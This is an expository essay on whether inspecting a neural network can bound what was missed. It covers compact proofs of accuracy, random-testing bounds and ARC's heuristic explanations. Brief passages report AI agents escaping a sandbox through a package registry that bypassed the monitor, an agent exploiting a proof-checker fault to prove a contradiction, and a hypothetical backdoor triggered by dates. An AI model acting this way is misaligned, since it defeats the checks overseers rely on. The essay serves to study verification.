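# Can an inspection of a neural network guarantee that nothing was left out?

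## What a completeness guarantee would have to say

Neural networks are the programs behind today's language models and image classifiers, and behind a growing number of control systems. Developers choose an arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, and a training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers in it until the outputs are good enough. The developers do not choose the methods the trained network uses, and often do not know them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those methods from the finished numbers. Its practitioners can report what they have found in a network, but they can rarely say how much they have missed. A completeness guarantee is a stated bound, with stated assumptions, on what an inspection of a network may have missed.

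### Networks, tests and inspections

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training is over. An input passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, applies a simple operation and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, explain that a language model receives a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, updates that list layer by layer, and converts the last list into a probability for every token that might come next.

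A tester supplies inputs and judges outputs. An inspector reads the weights, records the activations, and removes or replaces components to see what changes, which is called ablation. Rai and colleagues compare the job to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. One well-known discovery is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already occurred. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and now breaks off at "Mr D". Two attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, together complete the name. One head records that "urs" came after "D" the last time. The other uses that record to raise the probability of "urs" as the next token. A mechanism is a part of the computation that produces some behaviour, like this pair of heads. An explanation describes how the weights produce the behaviour, and the unexplained remainder is whatever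 the network computes that the explanation does not account for.

Researchers inspect a network's internals because different internals can produce the same outputs. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), behavioural evidence can verify a hypothesis about a system only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same observations. For example, two networks might write equally sound code throughout a test, even though one of them inserts a security hole whenever the prompt contains a date after 2030. If no test prompt contains such a date, the networks' test records will be identical, but their weights will still differ, so an inspector has at least something to find.

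### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee needs a property (or a class of flaw it limits), an input domain, a strength and a set of assumptions. If any of these is missing, a reader cannot tell what the guarantee excludes.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a general template for theorems about how well a network performs:

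E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, for pairs (l, t) drawn from D

Here M is the network, t is an input and l is the correct answer. The function f scores the network's output against that answer, D is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and answers, E is the average over D, and b is the number the theorem guarantees. The networks in the experiments received four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. The score was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gave equal weight to all 64⁴ (16,777,216) sequences, so b was a lower bound on accuracy.

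The function f expresses the property to be guaranteed, which can be anything that someone has formally specified. A specification is trivial to write for picking the largest of four numbers but far harder for "does not mislead its user". A theorem about some other f can't replace one about misleading users.

D is the input domain, which may be a finite set, a probability distribution, or a small neighbourhood around a single input. A bound that holds on one domain cannot be assumed to hold on another without a further argument connecting the two.

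A guarantee can have one of three strengths. A worst-case guarantee rules out the failure on every input in the domain. An average-case guarantee limits how often or how badly the network fails across the whole domain, but doesn't identify the inputs on which it fails. A statistical guarantee uses a sample to limit the same average, so it comes with a confidence level and a small chance that the sample was misleading. An average-case guarantee can be much weaker than a worst-case one. The 151 networks that Gross and colleagues trained on this task averaged 99.92% accuracy, which still means about 13,000 wrong answers per network over 16.8 million sequences.

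When people can list all the inputs, they can check them all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes this for aviation. The method compares a network with a formal table of correct answers at every point of a discretised input space and corrects every deviation. The resulting guarantee is deterministic, and stronger than any statistical one. But the method requires a table of correct answers and an input space that engineers can sensibly divide into a grid. Language has neither, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of a hundred tokens. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, state the difficulty in logical terms: safety is a claim about every input, so a list of passed tests establishes it only when somebody knows that the list is complete.

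A statistical guarantee requires less. In the scheme Levy and Perl describe in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a regulator sets an acceptable probability of failure and an input domain, and a sampling program then computes an upper bound on the failure rate without access to the network's internals. They report that for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, the sampled figures came within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. The method relies on the assumption that the network's confidence in its leading wrong answer follows a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this does not hold everywhere. It also treats disturbances as random and does not account for deliberate attacks.

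Even a full proof rests on assumptions. Kang and Kim name four for any proof of safety: the program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs, the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it, and the system in the proof matches the system in use. The first assumption has failed in practice. A 2026 release of the proof checker Lean fixed three faults that let it accept invalid proofs, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two separate proofs of a contradiction. A software update can fix a faulty checker, but not a definition of safety that omits the harm that later occurs.

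### Bounds on behaviour and lists of mechanisms

A proof that a network answers correctly on at least 95% of its inputs accounts for every mechanism inside the network, including those nobody has identified, because the 95% bound already includes their effects on the answers. But the proof covers only the property that someone stated beforehand. A theorem about accuracy doesn't rule out a mechanism that leaks private training data without lowering accuracy.

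An inspector who lists a network's mechanisms, by contrast, does not need to specify a property in advance and may find something that nobody would have thought to ask about. But the list does not show what is missing from it. For example, finding the two heads that complete "Dursley" does not rule out other components that react to the name. The entries can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case in which two research teams produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model with contradictory mechanisms, and they warn that a plausible explanation may later turn out to be incomplete.

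In computer security, too, a list of exits can be incomplete. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running escaped from an isolated test environment, which the company had tested and validated beforehand. They got out through the environment's package registry, the one component with limited internet access. A monitor blocks only what passes through it, as Kang and Kim point out, and the path through the registry bypassed the monitor.

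Industrial inspectors test their methods by planting flaws and counting how many they find. For certain critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft, NASA requires a method that detects at least 90% of flaws of a given size, with 95% confidence. One accepted demonstration, described by Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, uses at least 29 specimens with deliberate flaws of that size. An inspector whose true detection rate was only 90% would find all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so finding them all meets the 95% confidence requirement. Koshti and colleagues insist that the planted flaws be no easier to detect than natural ones, since otherwise the test overstates the inspector's ability. Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*,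 therefore have a study's designers specify the type, size, location and orientation of the flaws, as well as the material and surface of the specimens. Engineers often plant fatigue cracks because these are hard to detect, which makes the result a cautious estimate for other surface flaws. The estimate still covers only flaws that resemble the planted ones. The same limit applies when a researcher trains a known fault into a neural network and counts how many inspectors find it.

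### Random testing as the baseline

Random testing requires no understanding of the network, so a guarantee from an inspection is worth the effort only if it improves on what random testing provides.

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a distribution D, runs the network on each, and sees no failure. Let p be the true failure rate on D. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the failure rate at which a clean record would be just 5% likely, and therefore solves

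(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the failure rate were higher than this, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n tests would be above 95%. Three million tests without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about one in a million, with 95% confidence.

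Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when none of a trial's n participants experienced a side effect, the trial shows only that the risk is probably below 3/n, not that it is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds the question of how thorough the methods for detecting the effect were. This question applies equally to software, because a test in which the network failed and nobody noticed is recorded as a pass.

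The bound holds only on D. If users change their habits, or an attacker starts choosing the inputs, the three million tests no longer bound the failure rate. A skilled attacker's failure to find anything does not yield a bound either, because the attacker's inputs are not a random sample from any distribution that matters in use, and a more skilled attacker might have succeeded. Sampling also handles rare failures poorly, as the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) observes, and these failures matter at scale. A service that handles a billion requests a day could fail a thousand times daily and still respect a bound of one in a million. Aviation uses a far lower limit, which Levy and Perl give as 10⁻⁹ failures per working hour for safety-critical functions such as flight control. To support that figure by the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without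 a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of operation.

An inspection could therefore improve on testing in two ways. It could bound the rate of failures too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, or it could cover inputs that testers cannot sample, such as those an attacker will choose next year.

### Another meaning of "complete"

In formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, "complete" describes how a verifier answers the question it is given, not whether an inspection overlooked anything. *Soundness and Completeness*, a guide to the verification of neural networks, calls a verifier sound if the network really has the property whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if it always reaches a yes or a no. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". The question is usually whether any change to a particular input, up to a fixed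 size, can alter the network's answer. A complete verifier can settle this for one photograph without establishing anything about another photograph, or about a property it was not asked to check.

### The four positions

Gross and colleagues hold that understanding a network's mechanisms can yield a compact proof, which proves a bound on performance and is much shorter than a check of every input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, also wants to verify networks by understanding them, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* relies on heuristic explanations. These assume no further structure until somebody points some out, and surprise accounting scores them in bits. Researchers who study circuits, the subsets of components said to carry out one behaviour, aim at a narrower claim, circuit completeness. They use ablation to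 test whether a circuit contains every component that the network uses for that behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues, against all of these approaches, that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly capable system infallibly, completely and in a feasible time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but allows that some restricted systems and properties may be verifiable.

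## The case for proof from an understanding of the network

Gross and colleagues propose turning an explanation of a network into a proof about its performance. Researchers who know how a network computes its answers can group the inputs it handles alike and do one calculation per group, which takes far less computation than checking every input. Where they don't know how the network behaves, they must assume the worst, which reduces the lower bound they can prove on performance. The bound therefore covers mechanisms that nobody has identified, because it already allows for the most harm they could do to the score.

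### A program whose run is the proof

To prove that a network's average score is at least b, Gross and colleagues write a program, C, and a mathematical argument, Q. The program reads a network's weights and returns a number. The argument establishes, for every network M′ of a given design, that this number never exceeds the true average score:

C(M′) ≤ E[ f(l, M′(t)) ]

Running C on one particular network then yields b. The complete proof consists of Q and a trace of the run, which records every step the computer took. Q is short compared with a list of weights, so the proof is about as long as the trace. Gross and colleagues estimate this length by counting arithmetic operations.

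Two trivial programs mark the extremes. One returns 0 for any network, which is a true but useless bound. The other, brute force, runs the network on every input and returns the exact score. A compact proof lies between them, and its quality depends on its length and on how close b is to the true score.

Since Q covers every network of the design, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) builds this into its version of the method. Its program takes the explanation as a separate input and must return a valid bound even when the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only make the bound looser. Without this rule, a researcher could write "the accuracy is 100%" into the explanation and get that figure back.

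The same requirement determines how researchers treat the unexplained remainder. A good score after an ordinary ablation is evidence that the ablated parts do little, but only for the replacement values the researchers tried. In a pessimal ablation, they set the remainder to the possible values that hurt performance most. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of every rival. If the remainder can shift that lead by at most 3 points, the answer is certain to be right. If the best available limit on the shift is 8 points, the program must count the answer as wrong, even if the real shift is only 0.1 points.

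### How the networks find the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on the 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers. The networks are transformers, the design behind language models, with one layer and one attention head. Each number from 0 to 63 is a token. Every training run used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of those possible, and took under an hour on an ordinary processor. The runs differed only in their random starting points.

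The networks give their answer at the last position in the sequence. There the attention head computes a score for each of the four tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of what it reads from the tokens. A separate path carries the last token directly to the output.

The trained networks solve the task by attending to larger tokens and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a token by 1 multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the two largest tokens are 50 and 49, the 50 gets about 77% of their combined weight, and if they are 50 and 47, it gets about 98%. The head then raises the output scores of the tokens it has read, in proportion to their weights, and the largest token usually gets the highest score.

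Several measurements support this account. Singular value decomposition splits a table of numbers into simple patterns ranked by strength. In the strongest pattern in the attention scores, larger tokens score higher almost regardless of the last token. Its strength is about 7,800, and that of the next strongest is about 13. Copying works for all tokens above roughly 6. It can fail for smaller ones, but this matters only when all four tokens are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The order of the tokens hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed its influence on the attention scores, mean accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

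### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, one "cubic" proof and 100 "sub-cubic" variants. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how fast the work grows with vocabulary size. The table shows a selection of the strategies, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks. The last column measures how much each proof leaves unexplained.

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
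|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores at the lowest cost | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

Brute force takes about 140 trillion operations. The cubic proof takes about 34 million, roughly four million times fewer, and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. It works because the head passes on a weighted average of its inputs, so a mixture of two distracting tokens can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last and one other. For example, if a network answers correctly on every such sequence made from the tokens 10, 20, 50 and 30, with 50 as the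 largest and 30 last, it must also answer correctly on (10, 20, 50, 30). The program also assumes the worst about the order of the tokens, so it doesn't have to check each arrangement.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three tokens, so it relies more on the explanation. Small tokens receive little attention, so their exact values should matter little. If the largest token is 50, the program might treat all tokens up to 46 as one group and assume the worst effect that any of them could have. If the network still answers correctly, that single check covers thousands of sequences. The program doesn't try to verify sequences in which another token is too close to the largest, and counts them all as wrong. For the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this rule alone counted about 6.9% of sequences as wrong, although the network answers nearly all sequences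 correctly.

The operation counts cover checking a proof but not finding it. For example, the program needs to know how large a gap between tokens is safe in each case. Gross and colleagues found these gaps with a search that took longer than brute force, though they think it would be easy to speed up. The proof's length also excludes the months people spend studying the network. This is normal in mathematics, where a short proof may take years to find, but it means that the claim of needing less computation than brute force applies only to checking the finished proof, not to the whole project.

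### The mean+diff trick

One piece of algebra raises the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof can establish from 0.349 to 0.702, with almost no extra computation. It is a small example of how knowledge of a network tightens a bound.

Suppose the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers is a sum, f(x, y) + g(y, z). The network answers correctly whenever this sum is positive. The program has to find the smallest possible sum, but it can go through only two of the three variables at a time. The simplest method is to minimize f and g separately and add the results. This gives a valid lower bound, but the bound may be lower than the true minimum, because f and g may reach their minimums at different values of y, and any real input has only one value of y.

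In this invented example, each variable has two possible values:

| | f at x = 1 | f at x = 2 | g at z = 1 | g at z = 2 | Mean of g | g minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 11 | 12 | −9 | −7 | −8 | −1 or +1 |
| y = 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 or +2 |

The true minimum is 11 − 9 = 2, at y = 1, so the network always answers correctly. The obvious method adds the 2 from the lower row to the −9 from the upper row and gets −7, which doesn't prove that the network is always correct.

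In this table g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z. The trick is to split g into its mean for each y, written ḡ(y), and the small difference that is left over. The mean depends on y alone, so the program can add it to f while still going through only two variables:

min [f + g] ≥ min over x, y of [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min over y, z of [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)]

The first minimum on the right is now 3, the smaller of 11 − 8 = 3 and 2 + 3 = 5, and the second is −2. Their sum is 1, which is below the true minimum of 2 but still positive, so the program can certify the network. The two minimums still come from different rows, but the mismatch now affects only the small leftover.

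The inequality holds for any f and g, but whether it helps depends on the network. If g varied strongly with z, the leftover would be large and the bound could be worse than the one from the obvious method. Whoever writes the proof therefore has to know which quantities barely vary. In these networks, several of the quantities that the proof adds up depend only slightly on the last token, so averaging over it loses little.

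### Longer sequences

The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, most of them on sequences of five, ten or twenty numbers, and reused the same proof strategies. For sequences of twenty, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof finished in under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with 91.4% for ten numbers and 94.1% for five. The networks' real accuracy on twenty numbers, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

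These results answer the objection that any proof about a network must amount to an exhaustive check. They don't show that the method extends to bigger networks, because only the input grew. The network still had one layer and one head, and it still used the mechanism people had already worked out.

### Measuring what a proof leaves unexplained

The accuracy bound depends on how much harm the remainder could do. Gross and colleagues also measure the size of the remainder, which they call unexplained dimensionality. They divide each proof into parts that use some knowledge of the network's structure and parts that treat a piece of the network as a black box, a lookup table whose entries the program must calculate. Unexplained dimensionality is the total number of entries in all the black boxes. For example, a piece with 64 possible inputs that outputs two numbers for each adds 128.

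Brute force treats the whole network as one table with 64⁴ rows, one for each sequence, and 64 columns, one for each possible answer, which makes 2³⁰ entries. The cubic proof uses the fact that the network consists of an attention head and a direct path, so it needs only three 64-by-64 tables and two small ones, about 2¹⁴ entries in all. The strategies with the fewest unexplained dimensions also replace most of the attention table with its one dominant pattern, which reduces the total to about 2¹².

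Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues could not explain the parts they were unable to shorten. For instance, they knew that the head copies tokens, but not how its weights do this with only 32 numbers per token, so every sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the copying table in full.

Unexplained dimensionality counts entries without weighting them by how much they matter, so a table of a thousand harmless numbers adds more to it than a single number that decides the answer. A low count doesn't imply a good bound either. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding had weaker bounds, because a shorter description of a network discards more of its details. The relation reverses among proofs of the same type and length, where the program could prove higher accuracy for networks whose attention scores more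 closely followed the single dominant pattern. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that a more faithful explanation yields a tighter bound when proof length is held fixed.

### Noise that cancels in practice but not in a proof

The main obstacle they report is what they call structureless noise. A trained network contains many small numbers that seem to do nothing. When the network runs, their effects largely cancel out, but proving this takes more computation than a short proof allows.

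If you add 32 numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, the total will usually be within about 6 of zero, because the typical size of a random sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. A program that doesn't look at the signs must allow for a total of 32. If such totals feed into a second round of sums, and those into a third, the worst case can grow to nearly 6 × 6 × 6, or about 200, times the typical case.

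Attention scores involve three successive sums of this sort, because they come from multiplying four matrices together. Gross and colleagues removed the leading patterns from each matrix and then asked how much the leftovers could change the difference between two tokens' scores. They compared several ways of limiting this error for one network:

| Method | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
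| Multiply all four leftover matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the largest singular value of each | 43 |
| Bound the matrices one after another, without multiplying any | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a token by 1 changes its attention score by about 7, so the real error of 1.85 is too small to make the head prefer a smaller token. An error of 97 would equal the effect of about fourteen such steps, enough to make the head prefer 40 to 50. An error of 2,732 would be about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63. All five figures are true upper limits on the same quantity, but the methods that take less computation give limits too high to be useful. When Gross and colleagues switched to the treatment of the attention scores that took the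 least computation, the accuracy they could prove fell from 0.675 to 0.316.

The noise did have some structure, however. When the researchers replaced the leftover numbers with random ones of about the same size, the largest difference averaged 1.31. The real network's was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. They suspect that training allowed larger errors on larger tokens because the largest number in a sequence tends to exceed the runner-up by more when it is high. So the explanation had missed a pattern, even in a one-layer network with a simple task. The pessimal treatment still covered that pattern, although no one knew it was there.

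In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross still ranked randomness among the biggest problems. He described projects that try to retrain networks to suppress the noise, which would leave less for a proof to bound. If they succeed, the guarantees will apply to networks altered to make them provable, and it would remain to be seen how much the alteration hurts performance. Alternatively, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case bound with a heuristic estimate of the noise's typical effect. ARC, which supported their work, has taken that approach because it considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They regard compact proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations, and treat the extension to much larger models as an open problem.

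### Proofs as a test of rival explanations

Researchers can also use compact proofs to judge how complete an explanation is. Wu and colleagues used them to settle the dispute mentioned earlier, in which two research teams published conflicting explanations of the same kind of network.

The task comes from group theory. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. One of the earlier teams says that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. The other says that the neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, and that a neuron responds in almost the same way to every rearrangement in a class.

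Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had overlooked. In their account, each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors, and each rearrangement only reorders that set. In one common case, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A network built exactly this way is so symmetric that it favours the right answer by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to check all 14,400 inputs.

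Real networks follow the pattern only approximately, and the proof has to account for the difference. It proceeds in four steps:

1. From the explanation, the program builds an idealised network that follows the pattern exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. It computes an upper limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones.
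4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit. On these, the real network must be right.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and ran the program on each. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. The saving is modest at this size, but it would grow in proportion to the number of rearrangements. For 45% of the networks, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95%. The average proven accuracy was only 50.4%, because the results fell into two clusters, one close to 100% and one at 0%. A similar program based on the coset explanation could not prove an accuracy above 0% for any network.

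When Wu and colleagues investigated the failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been constant across neurons was not. In others, neurons that the pattern required were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%. The researchers discovered these departures only because the proofs failed. This is probably the best practical argument for the method so far, because it shows that the bound dropped when an explanation left something out.

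The test is better at confirming an explanation than at refuting one. A tight bound is strong evidence that an explanation accounts for what matters to the score. A vacuous bound may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the researchers were too pessimistic in turning it into a program. Wu and colleagues concede that such pessimism could be part of the reason for the coset explanation's 0%. The coset team had tested its explanation with interventions, in which researchers alter a network's internals and observe the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the coset explanation can't hold. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the interventions would not have exposed the mistake.

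### Adding numbers on a circle

The networks that pick the largest number have no MLP layers. An MLP layer is a block of neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and, in the usual simple version, outputs zero if the total is negative. Large language models contain many MLP layers, which are harder to summarise than attention heads. A chain of linear steps can be combined into one, but the cut-off at zero prevents this, so every layer adds numbers that a proof must deal with.

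Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, as if on a clock face with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that such networks turn each number into an angle. They had also found that the waves entering the MLP layer depend on half the sum of the two numbers, and the waves leaving it depend on the full sum. But they had established this by brute force, running the layer on all the inputs, and had not explained how the neurons double the angle.

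Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. For input numbers a and b, a candidate answer c and a frequency k, the identity is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b on the clock face, so a network that computes it gives the right answer the highest score. The network can only approximate an integral, by adding up thin rectangles under the curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and its weights set the rectangle's width and the value of φ at which the neuron computes the curve's height.

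This explanation gives a bound on the network's error that takes only one pass through the neurons to compute and holds for every a, b and c. The main part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle's height can differ from the curve by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron evaluates it. Adding up these limits gives the bound. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Any figure below 100% counts as non-vacuous here. The actual error was between 3% and 5%.

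Most of the difference comes from cancellation, as it did with the attention scores. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly offset each other, but Yip and colleagues knew no efficient way to account for this in the proved limit. They also trained 150 more networks to see whether the pattern was general. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and its output. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total. The actual errors were small for 82% of these frequencies, and for them the median proved limit was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that ignores the integral.

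The theorem in this case bounds the error of one calculation inside the network, but not the network's accuracy. When Yip and colleagues compared the network's final outputs with the formula that their explanation implied, the formula accounted for 86% of the variation, while a formula from earlier work accounted for 98%. They traced the gap to a weaker signal that their explanation had missed. Most neurons also respond at twice their main frequency, and this supports the right answer on exactly those inputs where the main signal almost vanishes. The bound on the integral did not reveal this second mechanism, because the mechanism has no effect on how well the rectangles fit the main curve.

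For each of these tasks, people worked out the mechanism and then wrote the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs automatically from a trained replacement network, though the bounds are still vacuous for a full model.

### What the bound covers

The cubic proof, whose average bound is 95.3%, identifies sequences on which the network must be right, whatever mechanisms it contains. The guarantee for those sequences is worst-case, so an attacker choosing among them could not find an error. About 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences remain uncertified, although the networks fail on only about 13,000. A hidden mechanism that produced a wrong answer on one particular sequence would be compatible with the theorem if that sequence was uncertified.

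If only average accuracy matters, random testing does better at this scale. Testing one of these networks on ten thousand random sequences would typically estimate its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence. The proof gives a looser figure, but one that doesn't depend on the luck of a sample. The program also bounds each group of inputs separately, so researchers can reweight the groups to get a bound for any other distribution over the same sequences. That bound may be poor if the new distribution favours the uncertified groups.

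The argument Q also treats the network's numbers as exact. Computers round them, so the proof does not strictly cover the network as it runs. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could bound the effect of rounding, but they left this for later work.

The choice of accuracy as the score is a stricter limit than any of these. Accuracy depends only on which token the network ranks first, but the network also ranks the other 63. Even networks this small have room to encode information about their training data in the order of those 63 tokens while still naming the largest number every time, and an accuracy proof can't exclude this.

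## The case for heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

A compact proof has to bound the noise in a network. ARC proposes instead to assume that the noise cancels out until somebody finds a reason why it doesn't. This gives an estimate of the network's behaviour rather than a bound, so ARC is trying to use surprise accounting to tell whether people have searched hard enough for such reasons.

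### Why ARC expects proofs to fail on large networks

ARC objects that a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might affect one another, including accidental ones, and allow for the worst error each could cause. That is why the methods that used less computation overstated the error in the attention scores so badly. Slides on compact proofs from the Topos Institute (2024) list exponential growth with the number of layers as an unsolved problem. They also list retraining, heuristic estimates and sampling as possible remedies for the noise.

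More generally, it is very hard to prove that something lacks structure. About a tenth of the known digits of π are zeros. To prove that this continues forever, a mathematician would have to rule out every pattern that might favour some other digit, and in 2024 ARC listed such a proof among those that people consider out of reach. Its other examples include the spread of a gas across a room and the output of certain cryptographic hash functions, which are programs that scramble data. People expect these results without a proof because they know of nothing that would prevent them.

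ARC explains why bounds loosen as networks grow, but it has not shown that large networks lack short proofs. Somebody may still find a way to bound the noise, or to train it away, that takes little compute.

### Presuming independence until someone finds a connection

ARC first set out its alternative in a paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Mathematicians had long reasoned this way informally, and Terence Tao had stated the principle in 2012. If you know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, you estimate the average of their product as

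E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

and revise the estimate if you later discover a relation. For π, this means treating the digits as random, which gives a best guess of 1/10 for the share of zeros.

Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, show how a revision works. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/ln² N, so there should be about N/ln² N pairs up to N, and they should never run out. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with all other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. The corrected estimate appears to agree with actual counts, but when Christiano and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that twin primes never run out.

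The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The method therefore assigns a probability of 1 to a false statement. Christiano and colleagues explain that this probability covers only chance, such as an unusually low number of primes in some range, and not the possibility that somebody will notice a connection that overturns the estimate. They call an argument with this weakness defeasible.

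Some connections are much harder to notice than those involving even numbers. The presumption of independence predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. One way to correct the estimate starts from a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. With much more work, mathematicians can show that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The method works better for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, where it predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but a mathematician found one in 1988.

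According to ARC, researchers who study circuits already reason like this. In one image-recognition network, the weights between two curve-detecting neurons suggest that the earlier one helps to activate the later one. To prove anything about the later neuron, a researcher would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the earlier neuron's effect. In practice, researchers assume there is none unless somebody points one out.

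A heuristic explanation assumes that the unexplained part of a network makes no difference on average, whereas a compact proof assumes the worst about it. If the network contains an unnoticed mechanism, the heuristic estimate may be wrong by any amount, and nothing in the estimate will reveal the error. ARC hopes to make its conclusions reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. In 2026, an ARC researcher accepted that heuristic arguments can fail, but held that whenever one does, a better argument exists that would account for the failure. ARC calls this idea the no-coincidence principle.

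### An estimate for the networks that pick the largest number

ARC tried the approach on the kind of network that Gross and colleagues had studied. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, took a network that picks the largest of ten different numbers and estimated the average probability it gives to the correct answer. (This is not the Wu who led the work on group operations.)

Wu's program roughly follows the cubic proof. It takes each possible largest number in turn and works forward through the network, from the attention scores to the attention weights and then to the output. At each stage it approximates the distribution of a quantity by dividing it into ten equally likely bins and storing the mean of each. Apart from this approximation, it can calculate the distribution of the attention scores exactly. After that, it repeatedly combines quantities that may be related,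 such as how strongly the network attends to a token and what it copies from that token. It treats these quantities as independent, whereas the proof allows for the worst combination.

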